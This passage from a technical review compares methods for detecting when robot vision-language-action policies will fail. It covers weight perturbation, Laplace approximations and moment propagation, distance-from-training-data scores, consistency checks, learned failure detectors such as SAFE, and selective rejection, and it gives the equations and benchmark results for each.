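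Lee and Har tested PFD on LIBERO-PRO with pi0.5, using 500 rollouts for each of 12 combinations of suite and change. These are the average AUROCs over the four suites:

| What changed | PFD | Variance of sampled actions | Action-chunk entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions | 0.836 | 0.774 | 0.765 |
| Surroundings | 0.843 | 0.786 | 0.874 |
| Objects' appearance | 0.919 | 0.883 | 0.889 |
| All 12 combinations | 0.866 | 0.814 | 0.843 |

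PFD had a higher AUROC than the variance of sampled actions in all 12 combinations. Both scores use the same formula and the same number of chunks, so this is good evidence for varying the weights rather than the noise.

The evidence that PFD beats action-chunk entropy is much weaker. Each method did better in six of the 12 combinations. About three-quarters of PFD's lead in the overall average comes from one combination, the Object suite with changed positions, where PFD had an AUROC of 0.640 and entropy had 0.428. Without it, PFD averages 0.886 and entropy 0.880. That combination is also PFD's worst result. With a threshold, its balanced accuracy there was 0.613, not far above guessing. If the policy has memorized where an object belongs, small changes to its weights may not remove that memory, just as two ensemble members can share it.

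PFD needs no training, but it does need a strength $\sigma$, and the best value seems to depend on the model and the robot. In simulation it was 0.6 for pi0.5 and 0.05 for OpenVLA-OFT. On a real arm, Lee and Har chose $\sigma$ again for pi0.5, using 30 rollouts in familiar conditions. The AUROC was 0.75 at a strength of 0.1 but only 0.40 at 0.3, which is worse than guessing. The simulation setting would probably have given a useless alarm on the real arm. Choosing $\sigma$ also requires some failed rollouts, although the method's appeal is that it needs no failure data.

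With the better setting, PFD scored 0.862 in the small real-robot test with the black cup, compared with 0.803 for the variance of sampled actions and 0.948 for a detector of unfamiliar observations. In simulation, a single perturbed copy did nearly as well as four, with an average AUROC of 0.852, so a user short of compute can start with one.

### Laplace approximations

PFD changes the weights in random directions, whereas a Laplace approximation uses the training data to set the size of the changes in each direction. It treats the weights as normally distributed around their trained values, with a covariance equal to the inverse curvature of the loss. If changing a weight barely raises the loss, the data constrain that weight only weakly, so its variance is large.

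For a big policy this is practical only for the last layer. Suppose that layer multiplies a single feature $\phi$ by a weight. The variance of its output is then

$$\frac{\phi^2}{\lambda + \sum_n \phi_n^2},$$

where the sum runs over the training examples and $\lambda$ comes from weight decay. If $\lambda = 1$ and the feature equaled 1 in 99 training examples, an output with $\phi = 1$ has a variance of 0.01. If the feature was zero in all of them, the variance is 1.

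Studies disagree about whether the approximation takes less compute than a second ensemble member. Römer and colleagues needed five hours to fit it to SmolVLA using every training episode, and half an hour to fine-tune a second member for 4,000 steps. The second member also gave a VFD score that tracked success much better. Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues needed 1.8 hours for a fit using 30,000 frames, and 6.5 hours to train a second member for 30,000 steps. The approximation more clearly saves storage, since the plain last-layer version takes about 1 MB and a second policy takes 1.2 GB.

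### Why BayesDiff's variance shrinks

The last layer outputs a velocity, but a gate needs the uncertainty of the finished action. One way to get it is to draw many sets of last-layer weights and run the whole sampling loop with each. BayesDiff, which Siqi Kou and colleagues published in 2024 for diffusion models, tries to avoid the repeated runs by carrying a mean and a variance through a single loop. For a flow with $T$ steps, one component of the action is updated by

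$$\mathrm{Var}(x_{i+1}) = \mathrm{Var}(x_i) + \frac{2}{T}\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_i, u_i) + \frac{1}{T^2}\,\mathrm{Var}(u_i).$$

The formula is exact, but BayesDiff approximates the covariance. It draws several plausible positions $x_i$ and checks how the trained network's velocity varies between them. In effect, it draws a new network at every step, ignoring that the same uncertain weights produced the current position and will produce the next velocity.

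The consequences are easiest to see when the velocity is an unknown constant $w$ with variance $v$, the same at every position and time. Each step adds $w/T$, so the finished action is $x_0 + w$ and its true variance is $v$, however many steps the solver takes. BayesDiff finds no covariance, because the velocity doesn't depend on position. It adds $v/T^2$ at each of $T$ steps and reports

$$T \times \frac{v}{T^2} = \frac{v}{T}.$$

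With ten solver steps, the estimated variance is a tenth of the true variance, and with fifty steps it is a fiftieth. Adding steps to make the solver more accurate therefore also makes the policy look more certain. Drawing a new dropout mask at every solver step would cause the same problem.

Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues proved that this happens in general. If $L$ limits how fast the velocity can change with position, and $\bar\sigma^2$ is the largest total variance of the velocity at any point, then the total variance that BayesDiff reports is at most

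$$e^{2L}\,\frac{\bar\sigma^2}{T}.$$

Tracking the covariances between action components doesn't help. The total doesn't vanish in diffusion samplers that add fresh noise at each step, but the remainder reflects the sampler's noise rather than uncertainty about the weights.

This matters for a gate because, in practice, the variances change order as well as shrink. If they all shrank by the same factor, a threshold set on held-out rollouts would shrink with them and the gate would make the same decisions. Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues ran 6,000 weight draws through the full loop on robomimic to find the most and least uncertain observations. BayesDiff placed at most 40% of them in the right group, and which ones it got right depended on the number of steps. When they used BayesDiff to choose demonstrations for fine-tuning, the result was 2.7 points better than random choice with 10 steps and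 2.9 points worse with 50.

### Coherent moment propagation

Their repair, coherent moment propagation (CoMP), keeps track of how the unfinished action and the weights vary together. Let $P_i$ be the covariance of the action after $i$ steps, $C_i$ its covariance with the weights, and $\Sigma$ the covariance of the weights. The matrix $A_i$ describes how a small change in the current action affects the next step, and $B_i$ does the same for a small change in the weights. The updates are

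$$C_{i+1} = A_i C_i + B_i \Sigma,$$

$$P_{i+1} = A_i P_i A_i^\top + A_i C_i B_i^\top + B_i C_i^\top A_i^\top + B_i \Sigma B_i^\top.$$

In the constant-velocity case, $A_i = 1$, $B_i = 1/T$ and $\Sigma = v$. After $i$ steps, $C_i$ is $iv/T$ and the variance is $(i/T)^2 v$, which reaches the correct value, $v$, at the last step. With $C_i$ set to zero, the final variance is $v/T$ again.

CoMP has two versions, named after two types of Kalman filter. CoMP-EKF computes $A_i$ from derivatives of the network. CoMP-UKF estimates it by passing $2D+1$ nearby points through the network, where $D$ is the number of values in the action chunk. On robomimic, both came within 0.2% of the variance from the 6,000 draws, while BayesDiff recovered 6% to 23% of it.

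The failure-detection results are less dramatic. Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues used the three robomimic tasks with displaced starting positions, and nine tasks from LIBERO-90, a larger LIBERO suite, that pi0.5 had not trained on. All the scores in this table use a last-layer Laplace approximation to vary the weights of one policy. The wide version of the last layer also receives the policy's image, language and robot-state features. The values are balanced accuracies:

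| Score | robomimic, plain layer | robomimic, wide layer | LIBERO-90, plain layer | LIBERO-90, wide layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BayesDiff | 0.652 | 0.740 | 0.633 | 0.664 |
| DECU | 0.752 | 0.775 | 0.591 | 0.605 |
| GU | 0.738 | 0.727 | 0.770 | 0.741 |
| VFD | 0.772 | 0.769 | 0.757 | 0.613 |
| CoMP-EKF | 0.739 | 0.760 | 0.685 | 0.679 |
| CoMP-UKF | 0.770 | 0.773 | 0.783 | 0.794 |

Repairing the covariance helped, since CoMP-UKF beat BayesDiff by 3 to 15 points. But GU avoids the problem by keeping each draw of the weights fixed throughout the loop, and on LIBERO-90 with the plain layer it was only about a point behind CoMP-UKF. Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues also ran a plain ensemble of weight draws with as many network evaluations as CoMP-UKF. It did equally well on robomimic and 3 points worse on LIBERO-90. Two separately trained policies scored with VFD reached 0.831 on robomimic, 6 points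 above the best result from a single policy. They were not tested on LIBERO-90, so it isn't clear whether that lead would hold for a large VLA.

CoMP-UKF is also too slow for most live monitoring. It took 1.85 seconds per decision with pi0.5, whose chunks had 70 values, and 3.38 seconds with SmolVLA, whose chunks had 350. CoMP-EKF took 11 seconds with SmolVLA. Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues suggest using the method offline, or where a missed failure would be worse than a delay. For a robot that has to react within a fraction of a second, a second fine-tuned policy with VFD is more practical if there is enough memory for it.

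The wide last layer addresses a different weakness. Because the last layer only has to output a velocity, the features it receives may have already lost much of what was unusual about the scene. Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues therefore append the policy's image, language and robot-state features to the layer's input, with weights of zero so that the actions stay the same. They tested this on ten simulated tabletop tasks by making the instructions vaguer, for example asking the robot to put "the fruit" in the bowl instead of the yellow banana. As the wording got vaguer, success fell, but the uncertainty scores hardly changed with the plain layer. With the wide layer, all of them except DECU rose.

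However, the wide layer made VFD much worse on LIBERO-90, so it doesn't improve every score. It also makes the score partly a measure of how unusual the observation is, because the appended features add variance when they point in directions that were rare in the data used for the fit.

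## Can distance from the training data serve as a confidence score?

If a policy reaches confidently for the spot where a pan used to be, its sampled actions vary little, and two ensemble members may make the same mistake. A distance score instead measures how much the scene differs from the training demonstrations, so it can rise when the pan is missing even if the policy's actions stay the same.

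The comparison uses features, the lists of numbers that a network computes before its output. Tokenized and flow policies both compute features, so the method can be applied to either, although the main studies tested only diffusion and flow policies.

### Mahalanobis distance

The simplest version stores the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the features over the training data. The score for a new feature vector $\phi$ is the squared Mahalanobis distance:

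$$d^2 = (\phi - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\phi - \mu).$$

Suppose two features each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are the same Euclidean distance from the mean, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are 4.2 and 80. The second point is much more unusual because the two features usually rise and fall together.

*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov et al., 2026) measures distance from the training data in the last layer of features before the action. In a flow policy, those features also depend on the sampling time and the unfinished action, so the same scene can produce different features each time. To remove this variation, *VLA-FAIL* computes the features at the very start of sampling and always uses the same random noise. At that point, any noise is equally plausible in any scene. Later, an unfinished action that suits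 one scene may be out of place in another, which would make the features look unusual even if the scene was familiar.

The last layer has a separate feature vector for each future action in the chunk. Seligmann and colleagues compute a separate mean and covariance for each position, then take the largest distance across positions. They measure accuracy by the area under the precision-recall curve, where random guessing would give an area about equal to the failure rate. On a real task with a toy mixer, using separate statistics for each position raised this area from 0.74 to 0.98 for X-VLA.

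A single mean and covariance can still miss gaps in the data. If a feature is −1 in half the training examples and +1 in the other half, its mean is 0, so a value of 0 has a Mahalanobis distance of zero even though it never occurred in training.

### Kernel variance

A score based on the nearest training examples avoids this problem. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026) uses the variance of a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which nearby inputs tend to have similar outputs. Observing the function's value at one input therefore reduces the uncertainty about its value at nearby inputs.

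Let $z$ be the new feature vector and $Z$ the stored training vectors. The similarity between two vectors is

$$k(z,z') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|z-z'\|^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

where the bandwidth $\ell$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The uncertainty score is

$$u(z) = 1 - k(z,Z)\,(K + \lambda I)^{-1}\,k(Z,z),$$

where $K$ contains the similarities between all pairs of training vectors and $\lambda$ is a small constant. With one training vector and $\lambda = 0.001$, the score is 0.001 at that vector, 0.63 at a distance of $\ell$, and 0.98 at $2\ell$. In the example with values at −1 and +1, a bandwidth of 0.3 gives 0 a score of almost 1. The score cannot exceed 1, so it barely distinguishes between scenes that are all far from the data.

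The formula uses the locations of the training observations but no output values, so the method needs no targets. It also needs no gradient steps, because it has no weights to learn. Fitting takes one pass of the policy over the stored observations and one matrix factorization, and it doesn't change the policy.

Keller and colleagues call each such score a head and test two on SmolVLA. KV-CTX uses features from the end of the vision-language part, together with the robot's state. KV-DEC uses features from the end of the action generator, taken at the ninth of ten flow steps with fixed starting noise. Both use late features because these should better reflect the information that determines the action.

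### Comparison with a two-policy ensemble

Keller and colleagues compared the heads with two ensemble scores, velocity-field disagreement (VFD) and GU, on the ten tasks of LIBERO's Long suite. They first correlated each task's average uncertainty with its failure rate. Then they tested referral, in which the most uncertain starting situations go to a stronger policy trained on all the tasks. If the original policy succeeds with probability $p_i$ in situation $i$ and the stronger one with probability $s_i$, handing over a set $R$ of the $n$ situations gives an average success rate of

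$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in R}(s_i - p_i).$$

The referral score averages the gain over every possible number of handovers. It is 0 for random referral and 1 for an oracle with access to every $s_i - p_i$.

| Score | Rank correlation with failure | Linear correlation with failure | Referral score | Minutes to score 500 situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KV-CTX | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.8 |
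| KV-DEC | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 8.9 |
| VFD, two policies | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 38.8 |
| GU, two policies | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.42 | 13.8 |

The heads and VFD do about equally well in rank correlation and referral, but a count of each task's demonstrations does about as well. The heads have a higher linear correlation because their kernel variance separates the tasks with demonstrations from those without. At the start, the policy had demonstrations for three of the ten tasks and almost always failed the other seven. The kernel variance falls nearly to its minimum on training scenes, so it divides the tasks into the same two groups.

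Even with the referral scores, the stronger policy still has to handle most situations. For the combined success rate to stay within two percentage points of the stronger policy's, the original policy could handle only 26% of situations with KV-CTX, 30% with KV-DEC and 21% with VFD.

KV-CTX was about 50 times faster than VFD in this test, but the gap would be smaller on a live robot. VFD took about 4.7 seconds per situation here, whereas the reduced version that Römer and colleagues ran on a robot added only 89 ms per decision. KV-CTX would also take less time on a live robot than it did here, because the policy already computes the features that KV-CTX needs.

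The kernel variance is also convenient for choosing new demonstrations, because the score for a scene drops once an engineer adds a demonstration of it and refits the head. Over 75 requests, neither head selected the same demonstration twice, while VFD selected an average of 69 different ones. The final success rate was 66% with KV-CTX, 62% with KV-DEC or VFD, and 55% with random requests. These differences come from only three training runs, so they don't establish which uncertainty score is best.

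### Which input is unfamiliar?

Because a head takes so little compute, an engineer can attach one to each input. Keller and colleagues did this for the workspace camera, the wrist camera, the instruction and the robot's state, using features from before the transformer mixes them. They trained new policies on all ten tasks and altered the starting scenes. The AUROCs here measure how well each score separates altered scenes from normal ones, whether or not the policy then fails:

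| Change | Workspace camera head | Wrist camera head | Instruction head | State head | KV-DEC | VFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly reworded instruction | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Workspace camera moved | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Wrist image blacked out | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Target moved 10 cm | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
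| Reported gripper position wrong by 3 cm | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Instruction for objects not in the scene | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The values near 0.50 mostly follow from the design, because a head can't respond to a change in an input it doesn't use. The separate heads could still help an operator decide whether to check a camera or rephrase an instruction. The state head also detected the wrong gripper position perfectly, while KV-DEC and VFD mostly missed it.

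In the last row, the instruction and the scene are each familiar, but the combination is new, so the four separate heads miss it. A head on the instruction features taken after the mixing reached 0.81, and one on the state features reached 0.99.

### Random network distillation and logpZO

Xu and colleagues instead train a small network to recognize familiar situations. Their framework, FAIL-Detect, uses only successful demonstrations for training and successful rollouts for setting the threshold. They compared nine scores within it, and the two best were random network distillation and logpZO.

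Random network distillation is the method behind FIPER's novelty score, the error of a trained network $f$ in reproducing the outputs of a fixed random network $f_T$:

$$\|f_T(O,A) - f(O,A)\|^2.$$

FIPER uses only the observations $O$, but Xu and colleagues also include the planned actions $A$, so their version depends partly on the policy's output.

The other score, logpZO, uses a flow that runs from observations to noise. Training pairs each observation $O$ with an independent draw of normal noise $Z$, and the network learns the velocity $Z - O$ along the line between them. For a new observation, the method takes the whole path in one step and measures how far from zero it ends:

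$$\hat Z = O + f(O, 0), \qquad \text{score} = \|\hat Z\|^2.$$

Xu and colleagues reason that a familiar observation should map to typical noise and an unfamiliar one to an unlikely noise value. Scoring an observation by how likely its noise value is avoids computing the divergence that an exact density would require.

However, the single step suggests another explanation for why the score works. At the start of the path, the network has no information about which noise goes with the observation, so its best prediction is the average noise, which is zero, minus $O$, or just $-O$. A perfectly trained network would therefore give every familiar observation a score of zero, not the score of a typical noise sample. In practice, the score measures the network's error in predicting $-O$, much as in random network distillation. Because $-O$ is such a simple target, a network might also predict it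 correctly for unfamiliar observations, and the score would then miss them.

The simulated tests used four robomimic tasks, each with and without a camera bump during the rollout. With two accuracy measures, this gave 16 comparisons per score for the flow policy. logpZO was among the three best scores in 11 of them, random network distillation in 10, and STAC, the consistency score from Agia and colleagues, in 9. Distance to the nearest of 64 clusters of training features was in the top three only 3 times. In 12 comparisons on real robots that folded a towel or wiped up a spill, logpZO was in the top three 9 times and random network distillation 8 times.

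The learned scores had a clearer advantage in speed. On one simulated task, logpZO took 0.04 seconds per decision, while STAC, with 256 sampled chunks, took 1.45 seconds. STAC usually raised its alarms after the average successful rollout would have finished.

Seligmann and colleagues later tried both learned scores, random network distillation and logpZO, on the last-layer features from VLA-FAIL. Averaged over six real tasks, the area under the precision-recall curve for pi0.5 was 0.73 with random network distillation, 0.76 with logpZO and 0.72 with Mahalanobis distance. For X-VLA, all three were between 0.90 and 0.92. The choice of features mattered much more than the choice of score. When they used features from every flow step with fresh noise, the area for random network distillation on pi0.5 dropped from 0.73 to 0.49. Mahalanobis distance is a sensible first choice because it does about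 as well as the learned scores and needs no training.

### Adding a consistency check

Some failures happen in scenes with ordinary features. VLA-FAIL therefore adds action chunk consistency (ACC), which, like STAC, compares successive plans where they overlap. If the policy executes $R$ of its $H$ planned steps, the overlap is $H - R$ steps, and the score before smoothing is

$$\frac{1}{3}\sum_{d=1}^{3}\frac{1}{v_d}\left[\frac{1}{H-R}\sum_{i=1}^{H-R}\big|a^{\text{old}}_{R+i,d} - a^{\text{new}}_{i,d}\big|\right].$$

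The sum is over the three coordinates of the gripper's position, and $v_d$ is the range of the new plan's movement in coordinate $d$. Dividing by $v_d$ makes a 1 cm disagreement count ten times as much in a 1 cm movement as in a 10 cm one. A minimum value for $v_d$ keeps the score from becoming extremely large when the arm is nearly still. Even successful policies occasionally change their plans, so the final score is a running average that gives each new value a weight of only 0.1.

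Unlike STAC, ACC needs only one action chunk per decision. If a policy could grasp either handle of a pan and then settles on the one it was already approaching, STAC penalizes the change but ACC does not. If the policy instead keeps both options open, it may sample the left handle and then the right, which raises ACC but not STAC.

Seligmann and colleagues found that ACC worked well when the robot made quick, jerky movements in unfamiliar scenes. Mahalanobis distance worked better when the robot kept retrying the same action or fell back on a default movement that didn't fit the scene, because its plans can stay consistent in both cases. VLA-FAIL raises an alarm if either score passes its threshold, and computing both adds only 1 to 3 ms to each decision.

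The real-robot tests included stacking blocks, filling a drawer, nesting cups and a long kitchen task, with roughly 80 rollouts for most combinations of task and policy. All rollouts ran to the time limit, even after the robot had succeeded, so failed rollouts had no advantage from being longer. These are the areas under the precision-recall curve, averaged here over the six tasks:

| Score | X-VLA | pi0.5 |
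|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| ACC | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| VLA-FAIL, either score | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Action-chunk entropy | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| Diff-DAgger loss | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| STAC | 0.48 | 0.78 |

These averages don't support adding the distance score to ACC, although Seligmann and colleagues argue that only the combination is reliable across tasks. ACC alone did as well as the combination for X-VLA and better for pi0.5. Most of the loss for pi0.5 comes from the kitchen task, where ACC reached 0.99 and the distance score 0.62. The distance result on that task was also unstable, with a 95% interval from 0.41 to 0.82 over three choices of the fixed noise.

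The better argument for the distance score is that it needs no smoothing and often raises an alarm earlier. It can also work when a policy executes each chunk to the end, which leaves ACC with nothing to compare.

### Unfamiliar does not mean failing

The main objection to distance scores is that a capable policy can succeed in scenes it has never encountered. Römer and colleagues' live tests of VFD support this objection. Only 58% of successful rollouts ran without an alarm under logpZO and 54% under random network distillation, compared with 81% under VFD. Based on the balanced accuracies, logpZO caught about 70% of failures, slightly more than VFD's 63%, but it interrupted more than twice as many successful rollouts.

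Xu and colleagues had a similar problem on real robots. When they set thresholds using only successes from familiar conditions, most scores produced many more false alarms in altered conditions, and in some cases flagged nearly every success. They argue that many of those successes were slow or jerky and perhaps should count as failures. That may justify some of the alarms, but a robot that stops whenever its movements are slow or jerky won't finish many tasks.

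Distance scores may flag more harmless scenes as policies get better at generalizing. The stored data usually come from fine-tuning, but a VLA may also have learned to handle a scene from its much larger pretraining set.

Keller and colleagues accept that unfamiliarity and harm are different, but argue that they are still fairly well correlated. Across their altered scenes, the changes that KV-CTX, KV-DEC and VFD detected most easily also tended to reduce success the most, with rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.79. But there were large exceptions. Some changes that KV-DEC detected almost perfectly reduced success by less than 20 percentage points, while others caused complete failure. Some that it detected only moderately well reduced success by about 40 points.

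Keller and colleagues also tested whether the scores predict failure within each task when the scenes vary in this way. The AUROC was 0.79 for KV-DEC, 0.76 for KV-CTX and 0.75 for VFD. This is the best evidence that a distance score can match ensemble disagreement. It also suggests that logpZO and random network distillation may have done poorly partly because they use observation features instead of the policy's late features. However, only the starting scenes were scored, so the result doesn't show how many false alarms KV-DEC would raise during a rollout.

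Even a correct prediction of failure is useful only if whatever takes over can do better. With the wrist camera blacked out, the original policy always failed and the stronger one succeeded half the time, so handing over helped. When an obstacle hid most of the target, the stronger policy did 9 points worse than the original. The stronger policy had also trained on the same kinds of changes, so this test was easier than a new environment would be.

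Seligmann and colleagues also accept that novelty alone is insufficient, so they add ACC. ACC helps catch failures in familiar-looking scenes, but it can't remove the distance score's false alarms, because VLA-FAIL stops the robot when either score is high. On the drawer task with pi0.5, the distance score alone flagged 61% of failures and 12% of successes, while the two scores together flagged 69% of failures and 33% of successes. Requiring both scores to be high, as FIPER does, would reduce false alarms but miss more failures. VLA-FAIL can also miss a failure that raises neither score, such as when the robot smoothly carries out the wrong instruction in a familiar scene.

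## Can a robot policy learn its own rejector?

Distance scores raise false alarms in unfamiliar scenes that a policy can handle, because they don't depend on whether the policy succeeds. A rejector trained on the policy's own successes and failures can learn to tell these scenes from ones where the policy fails. Researchers have trained such rejectors for robots, but only after freezing the policy's weights. SelectiveNet and Deep Gamblers train the rejector and the predictor together, which is much harder when the predictor is a policy that generates actions.

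### A detector on a frozen policy

*SAFE* takes its input from the last layer of a VLA, just before the features become token probabilities or, in a flow policy, a velocity. Each decision produces many feature vectors, one for each token in OpenVLA and pi0-FAST, and one for each planned action at each flow step in pi0. *SAFE* reduces them to a single vector $e_t$ by averaging them or keeping only the first or last.

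A small network then turns these vectors into a failure score. In the simpler version, a two-layer network $g$ (an MLP, or multilayer perceptron) scores each moment separately, and the failure score is the running total:

$$s_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} \sigma(g(e_\tau)).$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ keeps each term between 0 and 1, so $s_t$ is at most $t$. With $y_i = 1$ for a failed rollout and 0 for a successful one, training minimizes

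$$\sum_i \Big[\, y_i \sum_t (t - s_t) + (1-y_i) \sum_t s_t \Big].$$

This pushes the score up in failed rollouts and down in successful ones. Because the loss is linear in each term, the ideal term is 1 for features that are more typical of failed rollouts and 0 for the rest. The score is therefore closer to a count of suspicious moments than to a probability. Each term is also included in every later total, so in a rollout with 50 decisions, the first counts 50 times as much as the last. This weighting seems backwards, since many failed rollouts start normally.

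The other version uses an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a memory from one decision to the next. Its score lies between 0 and 1, and its loss is cross-entropy:

$$-\sum_i \sum_t \big[\, y_i \log s_t + (1-y_i)\log(1-s_t) \big].$$

The ideal output is the probability of failure given everything that has happened so far. In practice, training gives successes and failures equal total weight, so the output is the probability that would apply if half of all rollouts failed. This changes the probabilities but keeps their ranking the same.

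Both versions need only the final outcome of each rollout, not the moment when it went wrong. Training usually takes less than a minute, and the detector adds less than a millisecond per decision.

### Does the detector work on new tasks?

*SAFE* tests its detector on tasks left out of training: three of the ten in LIBERO-10, and one of four for each of two robots in SimplerEnv, a simulator that imitates real robot setups. Failed rollouts last longer in LIBERO, so a detector could score perfectly there just by measuring elapsed time. To prevent this, the evaluation stops each LIBERO rollout at the length of the shortest one for that task.

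These are the AUROCs. The nearest-neighbor score is the distance to stored features from successful rollouts minus the distance to stored features from failed rollouts. It doesn't require training a network.

| Policy and benchmark | MLP, seen tasks | MLP, unseen tasks | LSTM, unseen tasks | Nearest neighbors, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.727 | 0.735 | 0.725 | 0.695 |
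| pi0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 0.901 | 0.804 | 0.845 | 0.846 |
| pi0, LIBERO-10 | 0.735 | 0.733 | 0.711 | 0.703 |
| pi0 reproduction, SimplerEnv | 0.895 | 0.848 | 0.801 | 0.713 |
| Average | 0.814 | 0.780 | 0.770 | 0.739 |

Much of what the MLP learns about failure isn't specific to a task, since it loses only about three points on unseen tasks. In a plot of pi0-FAST's features, failed rollouts from different tasks move into the same region. One rollout enters it just after the robot drops a pot.

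The MLP's average lead over nearest neighbors is weaker evidence for training a network than it appears, because most of that lead comes from SimplerEnv, where each split has only one unseen task per robot. On the three LIBERO rows, the MLP averages 0.757 and nearest neighbors 0.748. Both scores use recorded failures, which probably matters more than training a network. But failure data alone isn't enough, since random network distillation and logpZO, each adapted to compare successes with failures in the same way, averaged 0.66 and 0.71 on unseen tasks.

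All the methods did much worse on a real Franka arm. With 13 everyday tasks, such as closing a drawer or unfolding a cloth, the MLP was still the best, but its AUROC on unseen tasks was only 0.64. *SAFE* suggests that the tasks were too diverse for their failures to have much in common, and the plotted features don't separate here. For a robot that will constantly get new tasks, 0.64 is a better guide to expected performance than 0.78.

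### Failures are the training data

The real-robot test used 30 successful and 30 failed rollouts per task, or 390 failures in all. Failures are easy to collect from a weak policy, but a policy that fails 2% of the time needs about 1,500 attempts to produce 30 of them. The SimplerEnv test left out one task, picking up a can of Coke, because the policy succeeded 98% of the time. A detector like this is therefore hardest to train for the policies people would most want to deploy. Collecting the failures it needs would also mean breaking things in some cases.

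Letting a person intervene can provide a useful signal more safely. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) uses a switch-to-human function to determine, from the current state and the robot's proposed action, whether to ask for help. This gate operates while the policy is still learning, but it is meant to select when the expert should demonstrate.

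### Could SelectiveNet's loss train a flow policy?

A limited search of preprints found no robot policy trained with SelectiveNet's selection head or the gambler's loss, though the search for the latter was less direct. Without experiments, the best available evidence about how these methods would behave in robot policies is an analysis of their losses.

SelectiveNet already works for regression, without class probabilities. Salem, Ahmed and colleagues (2022), in *Gumbel-Softmax Selective Networks*, trained selective networks on three regression datasets, including the data on concrete samples used in the SelectiveNet paper. SelectiveNet, trained with a better learning-rate schedule, had a squared error of 32.8 with no abstention and 14.4 at 50% coverage. Their own version, whose gate makes random yes-or-no choices during training instead of assigning fractional weights, reached 11.2.

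For a flow policy, the selective risk would be

$$\frac{\sum_i g(o_i)\,\big\|v_\theta(x_{t,i},\, t_i,\, o_i) - (x_{1,i} - x_{0,i})\big\|^2}{\sum_i g(o_i)},$$

with the same coverage penalty as before. The gate should receive only the observation $o$. If it also received the unfinished action and the time $t$, it could meet its coverage target by rejecting the noisiest inputs, and the policy would barely learn how to begin a movement.

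The first difficulty is that a perfect policy still has a loss. Xu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Improving Diffusion Models by Estimating the Optimal Loss Value*, prove that the lowest possible loss is an average conditional variance, which depends on the data and the noise schedule but not on the network. At the start of the path, where the input is pure noise, it equals the variance of the demonstrated actions for that observation. Here are three situations with a pan, counting only the position along one line:

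| Situation | Loss at the start of the path | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One handle, and the policy reaches for it | 0 | Succeeds |
| Two handles 10 cm apart, and the policy picks either | 25 cm² | Succeeds |
| One handle, and the policy reaches 3 cm to the side | 9 cm² | Fails |

The average loss is 11.3 cm². SelectiveNet's gate value falls wherever the loss is above the selective risk, so the gate would start by rejecting the pan with two handles and accepting the missed grasp. Rejecting variable cases makes sense when predicting concrete strength, because an unpredictable strength means a larger error, but unpredictability does no harm when both grasps are good.

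Because the gate's value weights each training example, the policy would also learn less from the demonstrations that show alternatives. SelectiveNet's auxiliary head, which doesn't use the gate, would limit this damage but wouldn't correct the gate's ranking.

A gate that used only the later part of the path would be less affected by there being several good actions, but it would miss wrong choices. In *Stable Velocity*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the variance of the velocity target on artificial data and images, and found it close to zero near the finished sample and large near pure noise. Late in the path, having two good grasps would therefore add almost nothing to the loss. But at $t = 0.9$ the input already consists mostly of the demonstrated action, so a policy that would never choose that action can still complete it from there with a low loss.

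Another idea is to subtract the lowest possible loss and train the gate on the remainder. The estimator from Xu, Luo and colleagues does this for image datasets by comparing each noisy input with many training examples. A robot's gate would need the lowest loss for each observation, but demonstrations rarely repeat an observation exactly. With one demonstration per observation, the estimated lowest loss is zero, because the data can't show which other actions would have been acceptable. A large network could also memorize that action, leaving the gate as little to learn from in the training loss as SelectiveNet's gate had on CIFAR-100.

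The second, more basic difficulty is that demonstrations contain no failures, so even an ideal gate would learn which situations are hard to imitate, not which ones the policy will fail in. For example, no demonstration contains a steady reach toward a missing pan. Replacing the imitation loss with the outcome of the policy's own rollouts would address this, but if the policy is then frozen, the best gate is a threshold on the probability of failure, which the LSTM version of *SAFE* already estimates. Joint training could improve on this only if the policy also changed in response to the gate, for instance through reinforcement learning.

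### A stopping rule that needs no failures

In theory, an agent can learn both a policy and a stopping rule from demonstrations alone. In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) study an agent, such as a robot, that moves to an environment with different dynamics. They want it to stop rarely in the old environment and to do about as well as the expert in the new one until it stops.

The SeqRejectron algorithm starts with all the policies in some class that fit the demonstrations. It chooses one to act and a few others as validators, and stops at the first state where any validator would act differently. The hard part is choosing a small set of validators so that at least one would act differently before the acting policy departs from the expert, whose actions in the new environment are unknown.

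The main argument relies on symmetry. Suppose the expert and $K$ validators are independent draws from the same distribution over policies. Each of the $K+1$ is equally likely to be the first to disagree with the acting policy, so the probability that the expert disagrees before any validator does, and the departure is missed, is at most $1/(K+1)$, or 1/11 with ten validators. A result from game theory extends this argument to an expert who isn't a random draw, provided the algorithm picks its validators from a suitable distribution. The number of validators doesn't depend on the task's length. When costs are sparse, the number of demonstrations needed doesn't either, whereas treating each step as a separate decision multiplies that number by the square of the task's length.

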